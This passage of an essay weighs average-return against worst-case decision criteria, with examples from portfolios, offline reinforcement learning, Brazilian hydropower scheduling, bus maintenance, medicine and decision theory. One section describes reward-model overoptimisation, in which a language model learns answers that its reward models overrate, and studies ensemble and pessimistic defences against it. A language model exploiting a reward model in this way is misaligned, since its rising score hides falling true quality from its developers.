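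With this ban on both portfolios, the advantage of ignoring the means largely disappears. On ten-year windows, the mean–variance portfolio had the higher Sharpe ratio in four of the six datasets and the higher certainty equivalent, here the average return minus half the variance, in five. In those five, its raw average was therefore higher too, unless the minimum-variance portfolio was somehow more volatile. These tests support the claim that caution can earn more per unit of risk, but they give much less support to the claim that it earns more outright.

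Results from other markets vary. *Optimal and naive diversification in an emerging market* found that some mean–variance strategies beat the equal split on Chinese shares, while minimum-variance strategies did not. The advantage of mean–variance methods was clearest when there were many shares to choose from.

Moghimi and Ku tested the mixed criterion itself with programs that divided money among US shares, gold and cash. The programs learned from the first 80 per cent of the period from 2005 to 2024 and were tested on the rest. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert one 100, the mean fell from 99 at w = 1 to 94 at w = 0.4 and 87 at w = 0. The tail average at q = 0.2 rose from 1 to 12 and then 33. Caution lowered the average return here, possibly because even a rough estimate shows that shares and gold earn more than cash. The figures at w = 0 varied a lot between repetitions,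 with standard deviations of 17 for the mean and 41 for the tail average.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

A program that learns from old records, such as a hospital's treatment data, has the firm's problem on a larger scale. It cannot try an action to check whether a high estimate is accurate. If the records contain one lucky result for a rare treatment, a program that maximises estimated return will choose that treatment for everyone.

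Pessimistic methods subtract a penalty that is larger where there are fewer data. Jin, Yang and Wang (2021), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved a guarantee for such a method, and the argument is easy to follow for a single decision. Let m(a) be the estimated value of action a, and suppose that its error is at most Γ(a). The pessimistic program picks the action c with the highest m(a) − Γ(a). If a* is the truly best action, then

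true value of c ≥ m(c) − Γ(c) ≥ m(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ true value of a* − 2Γ(a*)

The cautious program's loss is at most twice the error bound of the best action, however badly it has estimated the others. A program that picks the highest m(a) can only guarantee a loss of at most Γ(a*) + Γ(c), where c is the action it picks, and the records may hardly cover that action. If the error is at most 1 for the best action and 20 for a rarely tried one, the cautious program's loss is at most 2, while the other program could lose up to 21 if it picks the rarely tried action. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2021) draws the same contrast for whole policies. To guarantee a good result, the naive method may need data that are informative about every policy, while a pessimistic one can use data about a good policy.

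These guarantees concern expected return, so here planning for the worst case is a way to earn a better average. But they are upper limits on the loss, and either method may lose much less. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied single decisions and found that optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules all achieve essentially the best possible worst-case guarantee. For any rule that is optimal in one environment, there is another environment where it does arbitrarily worse than some alternative. They could justify pessimism only by using a criterion that sets a lower standard when the value of the best action is hard to predict.

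The choice therefore depends on how often the doctors who produced the records used the best treatment. Competent doctors use good treatments often, so the best treatment has a small error bound and pessimism works well. If the doctors seldom tried the best treatment, a pessimistic program will probably reject it.

In Moghimi and Ku's experiments, extra caution raised the average in some cases and lowered it in others. Their programs learned from fixed records of a simulated HIV treatment and three simulated robots. Every program was penalized for departing from the recorded actions, so even the mean-only versions were cautious about gaps in the data. The mixed versions also put weight on the tail average over chance outcomes, with w = 0.4 and q = 0.1 for HIV and w = q = 0.2 for the robots. The scale is the same as in the portfolio test.

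| Task | Mean-only: mean | Mean-only: tail | Mixed: mean | Mixed: tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 71.8 | 37.3 | 76.0 | 43.7 |
| Walking robot | 86.3 | 69.8 | 88.7 | 81.9 |
| Running robot | 52.8 | 43.2 | 52.8 | 38.6 |
| Hopping robot | 68.3 | 56.6 | 54.2 | 43.4 |

In the HIV simulator, the mixed program earned more on average than the program trained only to maximise the average. The gain of 4 points is large compared with the standard deviation of about 1 between repetitions. An exact optimiser of the mean would have earned at least as much as the mixed program, so the mean-only program must have lost those points through its limited data or its training. Adding the tail average happened to offset some of that loss.

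For the hopping robot, the mixed program did worse on both measures, although the results varied so much between repetitions that the difference may be partly chance. Moghimi and Ku suggest a reason that applies widely. A low percentile rests on fewer observations than the mean, so its estimate is noisier. With little data, the tail average is often even less reliable than the mean.

Combining several kinds of caution can be much worse. A method called CQL lowers the estimated values of actions that the records do not support. Its risk-averse version, CODAC, also learns the whole distribution of returns and applies a tail measure at every step. On the walking robot, CQL had a mean of 78 and a tail average of 52, while CODAC had 6 and 3. On the running robot, CQL had 58 and 22, while CODAC had 27 and 14. CODAC also did poorly in the HIV task, and Moghimi and Ku think the combined caution kept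 it from reaching the states with high rewards. CODAC's tail averages were low too, so it gave up average return without gaining protection against bad outcomes. This suggests that the approximation and the training caused the poor results, rather than the aim of avoiding bad outcomes.

### Scoring by several reward models

Developers of language models face the optimiser's curse when they train on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If this training goes far enough, the language model finds answers that the reward model overrates. True quality then falls while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation.

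One defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Suppose five models each give one answer a score of 3, and give another 9, 8, 1, 1 and 1. Taking the mean favours the second answer, 4 against 3. A worst-case rule picks the first, because the second's lowest score is 1. A third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. The variance of the second answer's scores is 13.6. With a multiplier of 0.1, its score falls to 2.64 and the rule picks the first answer, but with 0.05 it still picks the second.

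Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared these rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement, so they could measure the quality that the smaller models were meant to predict. When the reward models were used to pick the best of many answers from the language model, worst-case and variance-penalised scoring practically eliminated overoptimisation and improved true performance by up to 70 per cent. When the language model was instead trained on the scores by reinforcement learning, both cautious rules always reduced overoptimisation and beat a single reward model. Adding a small penalty to either rule for moving away from the original language model prevented overoptimisation without reducing performance.

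Some of that gain came from using five models instead of one, because averaging cancels errors that the models do not share. The plain mean worked well for choosing among finished answers, but it gave less protection against overrated answers under reinforcement learning, which searches harder for them.

None of the three rules can detect an error that all the models make. If all five overrate long answers, a long and empty answer gets a high mean, a high minimum and a low variance. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found such shared errors. Using ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models but didn't eliminate it. Ensembles of models that differed from the start of training worked better than ensembles of models that differed only in the last stage.

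Later work has looked for caution that does not depend on disagreement among reward models. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analysed writing N answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. They proved that a large N leads to overoptimisation. Their pessimistic alternative limits how strongly a high score can favour an answer that the original language model would rarely write, and they proved that its performance does not deteriorate as N grows. They too measured success by expected true quality, so this caution is meant to improve the average.

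Better data reduce the need for caution. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied training in rounds, where developers collect new preferences on the latest answers and retrain the reward model each time. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. A safety margin that suits the first round may therefore be too large a few rounds later, when a high score is more likely to reflect a good answer.

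## Models of real operations: power systems, maintenance and medicine

The computer models that schedule Brazil's power plants also contain a safety margin, and officials have changed its size four times. Since 2013 the models have used the mixed criterion, minimising a weighted sum of expected cost and the average cost in the worst scenarios.

### Saving water in Brazil

Brazil relies mainly on hydroelectric dams for electricity. Grid operators can release stored water, or burn fuel in thermal plants and keep the water for later. If they use the water and a drought follows, they have to run the most expensive plants or cut supply. If they save the water and heavy rain follows, the dams overflow and the fuel has been wasted.

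Suppose a megawatt-hour of stored water will save 500 reais of fuel if the coming season is dry, which has a probability of 0.15, and nothing otherwise. The water is worth 75 reais on average, so a planner who minimises expected cost runs only thermal plants that cost less than 75 reais per megawatt-hour. A planner who considers only the worst 15 per cent of outcomes values the water at 500 reais, and so would run a plant that costs 200, losing 125 reais per megawatt-hour on average. A mixed criterion with a weight of 0.6 on the mean and 0.4 on the worst outcomes values the water at 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 500 = 245 reais.

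Brazil's national models originally minimised expected cost. The country rationed electricity in 2001 and 2002, and Tekaya, in a thesis on planning such systems, notes that this raised the question of whether expected cost was a valid criterion. The government then introduced a minimum storage curve and a penalty for falling below it. According to CPAMP's *Desenvolvimento, implementação e testes de validação das metodologias para internalização de mecanismos* (2013), a report by the official commission on the sector's computer models, the curve was too weak to trigger enough thermal generation. From 2007 the government's monitoring committee, CMSE, could order extra thermal plants to run, but the spot price did not reflect these orders. The extra generation left more water in the reservoirs, which artificially lowered later prices, and the commission warned of a vicious circle.

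In March 2013 the national energy policy council ordered the commission to put risk aversion into the models themselves. The models use stochastic dual dynamic programming, which samples possible river flows for each month and works backwards to estimate how future costs depend on the water left in storage. Adding the tail average gives the most expensive samples more weight in that estimate, so stored water becomes more valuable. In *Risk neutral and risk averse Stochastic Dual Dynamic Programming method*, Shapiro, Tekaya and colleagues (2013) studied versions of the method with and without risk aversion on planning problems from the Brazilian system.

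### The choice in 2013

About 60 specialists compared several mixed criteria with a "risk-aversion surface", which penalises plans that could leave the reservoirs below a safe level at the end of the dry season. For each option, they divided the increase in expected fuel cost by the reduction in the expected cost of shortages. A mixed criterion with q = 0.5 and w = 0.75 had the best ratio in two operating studies and three ten-year plans, and a risk-aversion surface did in a study for an energy auction.

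Both parts of this ratio are components of expected cost. A plan that minimises expected cost exactly has the lowest possible sum of the two, so any other plan that reduces shortage cost must add at least as much fuel cost as it saves. The ratio therefore measures how cheaply each option reduces shortages on average, with no extra weight on avoiding the worst years.

CPAMP also published yearly simulation results for the Southeast region under one of the ten-year plans. The table shows their averages. Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour, in reais.

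| Criterion | Yearly chance of a shortage, 2012–2021 | Marginal cost, 2011–2014 | Marginal cost, 2015–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost only | 2.3% | 105 | 95 |
| Mixed, q = 0.5, w = 0.75 | 0.9% | 145 | 96 |
| Mixed, q = 0.2, w = 0.8 | 0.8% | 160 | 95 |
| Risk-aversion surface, mild | 0.4% | 143 | 93 |
| Risk-aversion surface, strict | 0.3% | 168 | 94 |

The chosen criterion cut the chance of a shortage by more than half. It raised marginal cost by 38 per cent in the first four years and by less than 2 per cent afterwards. Average cost probably rose by a smaller percentage in those four years, because the most expensive plant in use determines marginal cost and most of the power comes from cheaper plants.

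The mild risk-aversion surface did better on all three measures than the mixed criterion CPAMP chose. CPAMP judged the mixed criterion the best compromise between security and cost across all its tests, and also considered computing time and how developed each method was. The simulations support some protection against drought, but they do not show that a weighted sum is the best way to provide it.

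### How the settings changed

Official documents give the settings as a pair of percentages, the tail fraction followed by the weight on the tail average, so (15,40) means q = 0.15 and w = 0.6. The dates below come from a presentation by CT PMO/PLD (2026), the technical committee that now reviews the settings. The multipliers show how much each sampled outcome counts relative to its probability, and the last column applies each pair to the stored-water example.

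| In force from | q | w | Multiplier, worst outcomes | Multiplier, other outcomes | Value of stored water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 94 |
| May 2017 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 105 |
| January 2020 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.35 | 0.65 | 101 |
| January 2023 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 2.05 | 0.65 | 154 |
| January 2025 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 3.27 | 0.60 | 245 |

The small shift towards the mean in 2020 coincided with the introduction of minimum storage levels, another protection against drought. Before that change, CPAMP's *Consolidação das Propostas de Aprimoramentos metodológicos e Avaliação da parametrização do CVaR* (2019) tested tail weights of 30, 35 and 40 per cent on past years.

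The reasons for the 2023 change are clearer. In April 2022, CPAMP (2022) argued for giving the driest scenarios more emphasis because the models would then schedule about as much thermal generation as CMSE might otherwise order. In a February workshop, CPAMP (2022) had explained that it preferred to change the tail fraction rather than the weight because it thought this represented the system better.

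Officials did not intend the 2025 change as a large increase in caution, although it looks like one. At the same time, Brazil switched to a new "hybrid" version of its medium-term model, which represents the reservoirs in more detail. Slides published by Abraceel (2024), the association of electricity traders, recommend (15,40) for the new version because those values made it about as cautious as the old one. MME's *CMSE define os parâmetros do nível de aversão ao risco* (2026), a statement from the energy ministry, calls (15,40) in the new version equivalent to (25,35) in the old. The same q and w can therefore produce different amounts of caution in two models of the same power system.

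Good years also count for less than the mean weight suggests. The models apply the tail average at every monthly stage, so the multipliers compound, as they did in Petrik and Subramanian's portfolio problem. At the current settings, three bad months in a row count for about 35 times their probability, compared with about twice their probability in 2013. If the samples for different months are independent, about 14 per cent of years contain no month from the worst 15 per cent, and such a year counts for about 0.2 per cent of its probability. CPAMP's 2013 report described this effect but miscalculated it. With a pure tail average at q = 0.25, four stages narrow the focus to 0.4 per cent of runs, not the 1.6 per cent given in the report.

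### What caution costs in Brazil

For the latest review, the technical committee simulated 2026 with tail weights from 30 to 50 per cent, keeping q at 0.15. CT PMO/PLD's *Avaliação do nível de aversão ao risco nos modelos computacionais* (2026) describes four scenarios, which combine river flows at 60 or 80 per cent of their long-term average with reservoirs starting at their low level of January 2021 or their higher level of January 2025. The committee then compared the thermal generation that the models scheduled with the amount a reference curve required at each reservoir level.

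A tail weight of 35 per cent was the first to meet the requirement in full on average, while 40 per cent came closest to the existing level of caution. All four scenarios were dry, so they cannot show what either setting costs in an average year. The reference curve is itself very cautious, because its designers built it from a dry scenario selected with a tail average at 1 per cent. A close match to the curve shows that two cautious rules give similar results, but not that either balances caution well against average cost.

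The committee received 45 valid replies to its consultation. A tail weight of 30 per cent was favoured by 29 respondents, 35 per cent by 4, 40 per cent by 11 and 25 per cent by 1. Supporters of 40 per cent cited stable rules and recent dry weather, while opponents objected to higher energy prices. One respondent estimated inflation in 2025 at 4.26 per cent under the existing settings and 4.15 per cent with a tail weight of 30 or 35 per cent. In June 2026 CMSE kept 40 per cent for operations and pricing in 2027.

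Cost estimates vary widely. Miguel (2025), a critic of the current settings, cites system operator figures of up to 5.5 billion reais for their extra operating cost and 3 per cent for their effect on tariffs. He also notes that power for delivery the following year sold for 169 reais per megawatt-hour in 2024 and 237 in 2025, although the reservoirs were about 70 per cent full both times. From this he estimates an extra cost of about 18 billion reais to buyers in the free market. The price comparison is weak evidence, because the new model came into use between the two dates and expectations about demand and rainfall may also have changed.

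According to the minutes of a 2025 CMSE meeting, (15,40) had the lowest thermal generation cost of the settings at least as cautious as the existing model. That supports choosing (15,40) once the level of caution is fixed, but it does not address Miguel's complaint that the level is too high.

The ministry also cites actual operating results, reporting a large fall in system service charges in recent years. These charges pay for plants that CMSE orders to run even though the models would not schedule them on cost. When the models do schedule such a plant, consumers pay for it through the spot price instead, so lower charges do not show that total costs fell. They are, however, good evidence that prices now reflect operating decisions better, which was one of the aims in 2013.

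A comparison of years also cannot isolate the effect of the criterion, because the system keeps changing. When CT PMO/PLD added newly contracted plants to one of its very dry scenarios, the cost of thermal generation fell by 9.3 billion reais, more than the highest operating cost that Miguel attributes to the current settings. The record shows that a country can use a mixed criterion for years and adjust it in public, but estimates of its average cost and of what it saves in droughts still come from simulations.

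### Bus engines

Researchers can use data from a bus depot to examine more closely what a robust plan gives up, because they can simulate the same buses under different plans. *Robust Decision-Making Under Risk and Ambiguity* (Blesch and Eisenhauer, 2021) revisits the economist John Rust's classic study of Harold Zurcher, a manager who decided each month whether to replace a bus's engine or carry out ordinary maintenance. The paper uses 4,292 monthly observations from 37 buses. Maintenance costs rise with mileage, and a new engine resets the mileage to zero.

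The manager does not know exactly how far the buses will travel. An ordinary plan treats the estimated distribution of monthly mileage as correct. A robust plan prepares for the worst distribution in an uncertainty set around that estimate, and so corresponds to w = 0 across models. The set contains every distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the estimate is at most

F⁻¹(ω) / (2N)

where N is the number of observations, ω is the confidence level and F⁻¹ is the corresponding quantile of a chi-squared distribution. At ω = 0 the robust plan is the same as the ordinary one.

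With the estimated maintenance and replacement costs, errors in the mileage distribution barely affected the decisions, so Blesch and Eisenhauer raised both costs to make mileage matter more. The experiment is therefore a simulation based partly on real data, and it cannot show how much the actual depot would have gained or lost.

The robust plans replace bus engines later than the ordinary plan does. At 75,000 miles, the probability of keeping the old engine is 25 per cent under the ordinary plan, 33 per cent under the robust plan at ω = 0.5 and 43 per cent at ω = 0.95. In the worst case, buses cover more miles each month, so a new engine would also wear out sooner and provide fewer months of low maintenance costs. In the stylised machine problems, by contrast, caution led to earlier repairs, so a manager cannot assume that caution always means replacing parts sooner.

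When the true mileage followed the worst distribution in the 95 per cent set, the ordinary plan did about 14 per cent worse than its designer would have predicted. Like the optimiser's curse, this figure is a shortfall against a prediction. It is not the amount a robust plan would have saved, because heavier use raises costs under every plan.

Blesch and Eisenhauer moved the true distribution step by step towards worse cases to find out when a robust plan outperforms the ordinary one. The ordinary plan performed better until the true distribution was as bad as the worst one in the 20 per cent set, when the robust plan with ω = 0.5 overtook it. The robust plan with ω = 0.95 overtook it only when the true distribution was as bad as the worst one in the 50 per cent set.

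These thresholds may be harder to reach than they seem, because Blesch and Eisenhauer set N to 55, the average number of observations per mileage level, even though they had estimated a single distribution from all 4,292. If that distribution applies at every mileage level, the permitted divergence is 78 times as large as the data justify. With N = 4,292 and independent observations, the chance of a sampling error large enough for even the milder robust plan to do better is well below one in a million. Robustness would be more useful if mileage patterns differed between old and new engines, or if the depot changed its routes.

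A second experiment did not assume that the estimate was close to the truth. The researchers took a grid of possible mileage distributions, drew 100 samples of 55 observations from each, and computed plans from every sample. They then compared the plans' average performance under each true distribution.

| How the manager judges the plans | Best confidence level ω |
|---|---|
| Average over all true distributions | 0 |
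| Largest regret under any true distribution | 0.1 |
| Lowest performance under any true distribution | 0.36 |

The ordinary plan had the best average performance, so caution did not raise the average here as it did in some of the tests with limited data. But the ordinary plan ranked last on worst performance. Even a manager who cared only about the worst true distribution would do best with ω = 0.36, far from full robustness. One likely reason is that the uncertainty sets were rectangular, while the simulated buses followed the same distribution at every mileage level. Shrinking the sets partly corrected this mismatch without adding expected return to the criterion.

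### Medical decisions

In medicine, two credible models can predict different courses for the same disease, and a doctor has to choose one treatment plan before knowing which model is right. Steimle et al. describe several ways to choose. The planner can maximise a weighted average of a plan's value across the models, or its value in the model where it does worst. A simpler method is to average the models' parameters and plan for the single model that results.

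A small example shows how these methods can differ. Suppose a treatment works only if the patient responds at two successive stages. Success is worth 100, and the treatment's expense and side effects together count as a loss of 30. The probability of a response at each stage is 0.9 in one model and 0.1 in the other, and the doctor considers the two models equally plausible.

| Model | Chance of success | Value of treating |
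|---|---|---|
| Optimistic model | 0.81 | 51 |
| Pessimistic model | 0.01 | −29 |
| Average of the two values | 0.41 | 11 |
| Single model with averaged probabilities | 0.25 | −5 |

A doctor who averages results across the models treats the patient, while one who plans for the worst model withholds treatment, giving up 11 on average to avoid losing 29 if the pessimistic model is right. Under a weighted sum of the average and the worst-model result, the doctor treats when the weight on the average, w, exceeds 0.725. Using a single averaged model also leads the doctor to withhold treatment, because that model loses the information that good responses at the two stages tend to go together. In that case the loss of 11 comes from the averaged model rather than from caution, so putting more weight on the mean would not recover it as long as the doctor kept using that model.

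The example depends on strong disagreement between the models. With response probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the average chance of success is 0.2525, almost the same as the 0.25 from the averaged model, and every method leads to a decision not to treat. Steimle et al. also found in their experiments that planning for several models tended to help more when the models differed more, and that the results of different criteria tended to be further apart. When the models were similar, a plan for the average model could be nearly optimal.

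A doctor can also learn from the first stage. If the patient responds, the probability that the optimistic model is right rises from 0.5 to 0.9. But Steimle et al. consider only plans that depend on the current state and the time, because plans that use the patient's full history are harder to apply. Part of any loss in average benefit may therefore come from this restriction to simpler plans, whichever criterion the planner uses.

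Their numerical tests used machine-maintenance problems, so they show when the choice of method matters but not how it affects patients. Blesch and Eisenhauer list robust planning studies on hospital admissions, the timing of liver transplants and screening for bowel cancer. In 2021 they knew of none that used statistical decision theory to compare robust plans with plans that treat the estimates as correct. The cancer and HIV experiments described earlier do compare criteria, but only on simulated patients.

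## The argument for a weighted sum, premise by premise

The Brazilian planners adopted a weighted sum after comparing its simulated results with those of the alternatives. A more general defence needs four premises: the average matters, the average alone is not enough, the downside alone is not enough, and a weighted sum is a reasonable way to account for both. Someone can accept that both matter and still reject the weighted sum.

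### The average matters

A firm is considering 25 independent projects, each equally likely to gain 2 or lose 1. A manager who judges every project by its worst case refuses them all and gives up an average total gain of 12.5. Yet the 25 projects together lose money only if 8 or fewer succeed, which happens about 5 per cent of the time. Good and bad luck mostly cancel out over many such decisions, so it seems even a cautious manager should care about the average.

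In 1963, the economist Samuelson attacked this reasoning in *Risk and Uncertainty*. He had offered some lunch companions a bet with the same proportions, a gain of $200 or a loss of $100 on a coin toss. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take 100 such bets. Samuelson proved that these two answers can be inconsistent for someone who maximises expected utility, which is the mean of a number expressing how much the person values each outcome.

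The proof works backwards from the last bet. If the person would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth the sequence could lead to, they would rather stop before the last one, so 100 bets are worse than 99. The same reasoning removes the 99th bet, then the 98th, until none are left. The exponential criterion meets Samuelson's condition because its scores add up across independent projects. When θ is above about 0.48, it rejects the firm's projects whether the firm is offered one, all 25, or a million.

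Samuelson also denied that a small probability of loss is a good reason to accept the sequence. Someone who always picked the option more likely to leave them better off would accept a 51 per cent chance of winning a million against a 49 per cent chance of losing a million. Their preferences could also be circular. Suppose X gains 1 with probability 0.51 and otherwise loses 10, Y is nothing, and Z loses 1 with probability 0.51 and otherwise gains 10. X beats Y 51 per cent of the time, and so does Y against Z, but if X and Z are independent, Z beats X 74 per cent of the time.

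His theorem has a demanding condition, though, as he warned in a footnote. A manager might value each unit of overall gain at 1 and each unit of overall loss at −2.5. One project is then worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2.5 = −0.25, so the manager refuses it. Two projects are worth 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 5 = 0.25, and all 25 are worth about 12.3. These choices are consistent, because the manager would accept the next project whether the first succeeded or failed. Samuelson knew that a bend in the utility function at the person's current wealth could have this effect, but considered it a quibble, since a gift of one dollar would move the person off the bend.

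Later economists took the exceptions more seriously. Ross (1999) argued in *Adding Risks* that accepting long sequences of good bets is consistent with expected utility and quite common. Whelan (2024) examined the same question in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* for people who become less averse to a given risk as they grow richer.

Samuelson advised dividing risks instead of adding them. A hundred full-sized bets raise the largest possible loss from $100 to $10,000, but a hundred bets that each win $2 or lose $1 leave it at $100. If 25 owners share the firm's projects equally, each has a mean of 0.5, the same as from owning one whole project, but a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 1.5.

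The 25 projects are a weaker argument for the mean than they seem, because much of the loss comes from judging the projects one at a time. The tail average of the total at q = 0.2 is 2.0, so a manager who gives the mean no weight still accepts the set. At q = 0.1 it is −0.56, and a mean weight of 0.05 is enough to accept the set, whereas a manager who judges each project separately needs a mean weight above two thirds. If one hidden cause makes all 25 projects succeed or fail together, the mean is still 12.5, but the firm has an even chance of losing 25.

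The average is still relevant. Samuelson's expected-utility maximiser also averages over outcomes, but in units of utility rather than money. His theorem shows that facing a gamble many times does not by itself justify maximising average money.

### The average alone is not enough

Ruin is the usual example. A gambler starts with a fortune of 1 and in each round can stake any part of the current fortune on a fair coin flip that either triples the stake or loses it. Each unit staked gains 0.5 on average, so staking everything in every round maximises expected wealth. After ten rounds of this, the expected fortune is 57.7, but the probability of having any money left is 1 in 1,024.

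An expected-utility theorist will say that the mistake was to average money, and that the gambler should maximise average utility instead. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that each further unit of money is worth less to a person than the one before, and the standard version of this idea uses the logarithm of wealth as utility. A gambler who maximises the average logarithm of wealth stakes a quarter of the fortune each round. After ten rounds the expected fortune is only 3.2, but the gambler is never ruined and has 1.8 if half the tosses succeed.

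That seems right to me about ruin if the reward function measures how bad ruin is. Many reward functions measure money, fuel or minutes instead.

 

Model error is harder to deal with. Suppose a plan appears to return a steady 70 but has an unnoticed 1 per cent chance of losing 10,000 on each run. Its true mean is about −31. Even 300 runs without a loss would not rule this out, because a plan with that flaw has about a 5 per cent chance of producing them. The mean can depend most on the probabilities that are hardest to estimate from the data.

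A Bayesian would include the possibility of disaster in the prior, so the mean would already reflect it. The firm that shrank its estimates of untested plans did this, and it earned at least as much on average as the firm that used a safety margin. This approach works for people who trust their prior. Others must guess a prior or protect themselves against several, and that is when a separate term for the downside is most justified.

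### The downside alone is not enough

The best-known dispute about maximin took place in political philosophy. In the revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what position they will have in it. He argues that they would choose equal basic liberties and a "difference principle", which permits inequalities of income only if they benefit the worst-off. He describes these principles as the maximin solution to the problem of social justice.

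Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, replied with an everyday example. A New Yorker can take a tedious, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so under maximin the New Yorker must take the job at home, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job would be. His basic objection is that maximin violates continuity, because a possible outcome can affect the choice just as much when its probability is close to zero.

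Suppose the New York job is worth 10, the Chicago job 100 and death −10,000, and that taking the Chicago job carries a one-in-a-million chance of dying in a crash. A sum that weights the mean and the worst case equally scores the Chicago job at about −4,950, and the sum selects that job only if the mean's weight is above 0.99. But the job's tail average at q = 0.05 is 99.8, so the tail average selects Chicago without any weight on the mean. Harsanyi's objection is therefore a reason to stop using the single worst outcome, and adding the mean to that outcome barely helps. The mean should be added to a tail average for a different reason, which is that good outcomes otherwise count for nothing when options have equal or nearly equal tail averages.

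Rawls agreed that maximin is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". He thought it plausible when three conditions hold:

- The chooser has good reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities.
- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls himself supplied a counterexample to maximin. One option pays 0 or n, and another pays 1/n or 1. Maximin selects the second for every n, so at n = 1,000 it gives up a chance at 1,000 to guarantee at least 0.001. If the two circumstances are equally likely, giving the mean a weight of 0.03 is enough to reverse the choice at n = 10. Rawls answered that such extreme options do not arise in the design of a society, because the other principles of justice and the facts of economics restrict what is possible.

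Someone who meets the second and third conditions has a utility function that is nearly flat above the guaranteed minimum and falls steeply below it, so expected utility and maximin will often lead to the same choice. Harsanyi accepted that maximin gives reasonable advice when the option it selects has nearly as much expected utility as the best one, but he thought it gives the wrong advice in every other case.

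If the guaranteed minimum is too low, the second condition fails and maximin may not select the option the chooser wants. Suppose anything below 50 is intolerable and anything above it adds little. One option gives 40 for certain, and another gives 60 with probability 0.99 and 30 otherwise. Maximin selects the certain 40, which is intolerable. A person with these concerns should maximise the chance of reaching 50.

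The remaining dispute is whether one can do without probabilities. Harsanyi offers a choice between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses. Whoever picks the first bet acts as if the candidate's chance of winning is at least one half, and whoever picks the second acts as if it is at most one half. In his view, a person who follows maximin does not avoid probabilities either, since they act as if the worst outcome were practically certain.

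Rawls (1974) defended maximin on different ground in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*. He called the criterion for distributing goods and the rule for choosing under uncertainty "two very different things", and gave reasons for the first that do not rely on the second. He also answered one of Harsanyi's medical examples, in which a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The difference principle seems to favour the cancer patient. Rawls replied that maximin applies to the large institutions of society and not to a doctor's treatment of patients. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense", because the same question arises for a whole country's medical resources.

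Harsanyi has the stronger argument, but even Rawls's answer concedes a lot when applied to decision models. Ordering stock or replacing bus engines is a small-scale problem, the operator usually has some data on the probabilities, and profit above the minimum still matters. A grid operator facing a possible blackout comes closer to meeting the third condition, though not obviously the other two.

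### Three rules for combining

Leonid Hurwicz proposed an early compromise in a 1951 discussion paper. His rule scores each option by a weighted sum of its best and worst outcomes:

β · best + (1 − β) · worst

Among plans A, B and C, Hurwicz's rule selects B when β is between 0.125 and about 0.86. The rule is a precedent for using a weighted sum, but not for including the mean in it, because it uses neither the mean nor any probabilities. An option that yields 1 in one circumstance out of a hundred and 0 in the rest gets the same score as an option that yields 1 in ninety-nine of them. That may be tolerable for someone who knows nothing about the circumstances, but anyone who knows more would be making poor use of that information.

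Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, come closer. They start from the lowest maximum risk that any procedure can achieve, where risk means expected loss, and allow the statistician to exceed it by a stated tolerance. Within that limit, the statistician minimises the average risk under a prior guessed from past experience. The limit restricts the harm a wrong guess can do. When applied to the worst returns of the three plans, this method selects C if the tolerance is less than 10, B if it is 10, and A if it is 200.

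If the chooser may randomise, and judges a random choice by its expected results, each solution to such a problem also maximises some weighted sum. Otherwise the two approaches can differ. For example, if a plan E is added with a mean of 20 and a worst case of −5, Hodges and Lehmann's approach selects it when the tolerance is 5 and randomising is not allowed. Maximising a weighted sum of the mean and the worst case never selects E, because at every weight either B or C scores higher.

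The two approaches also reflect different values. Under a weighted sum with a positive mean weight, a large enough gain in the average can offset any fall in the downside measure. Under a limit, a plan that misses by even a penny fails, however high its average. Someone who regards certain losses as unacceptable therefore has a principled reason to reject the sum, whatever the value of w.

Daniel Ellsberg's rule matches the weighted sum most closely. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse.

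Ellsberg proposed scoring each bet by

ρ · (expected payoff under the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) · (lowest expected payoff under any reasonable distribution)

where ρ expresses confidence in the estimate. For bets of $100, with a best estimate of 30 balls of each colour and ρ = 0.5, the scores are as follows.

| Bet on | Best estimate | Lowest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
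| Black | 33.3 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Red or yellow | 66.7 | 33.3 | 50 |
| Black or yellow | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

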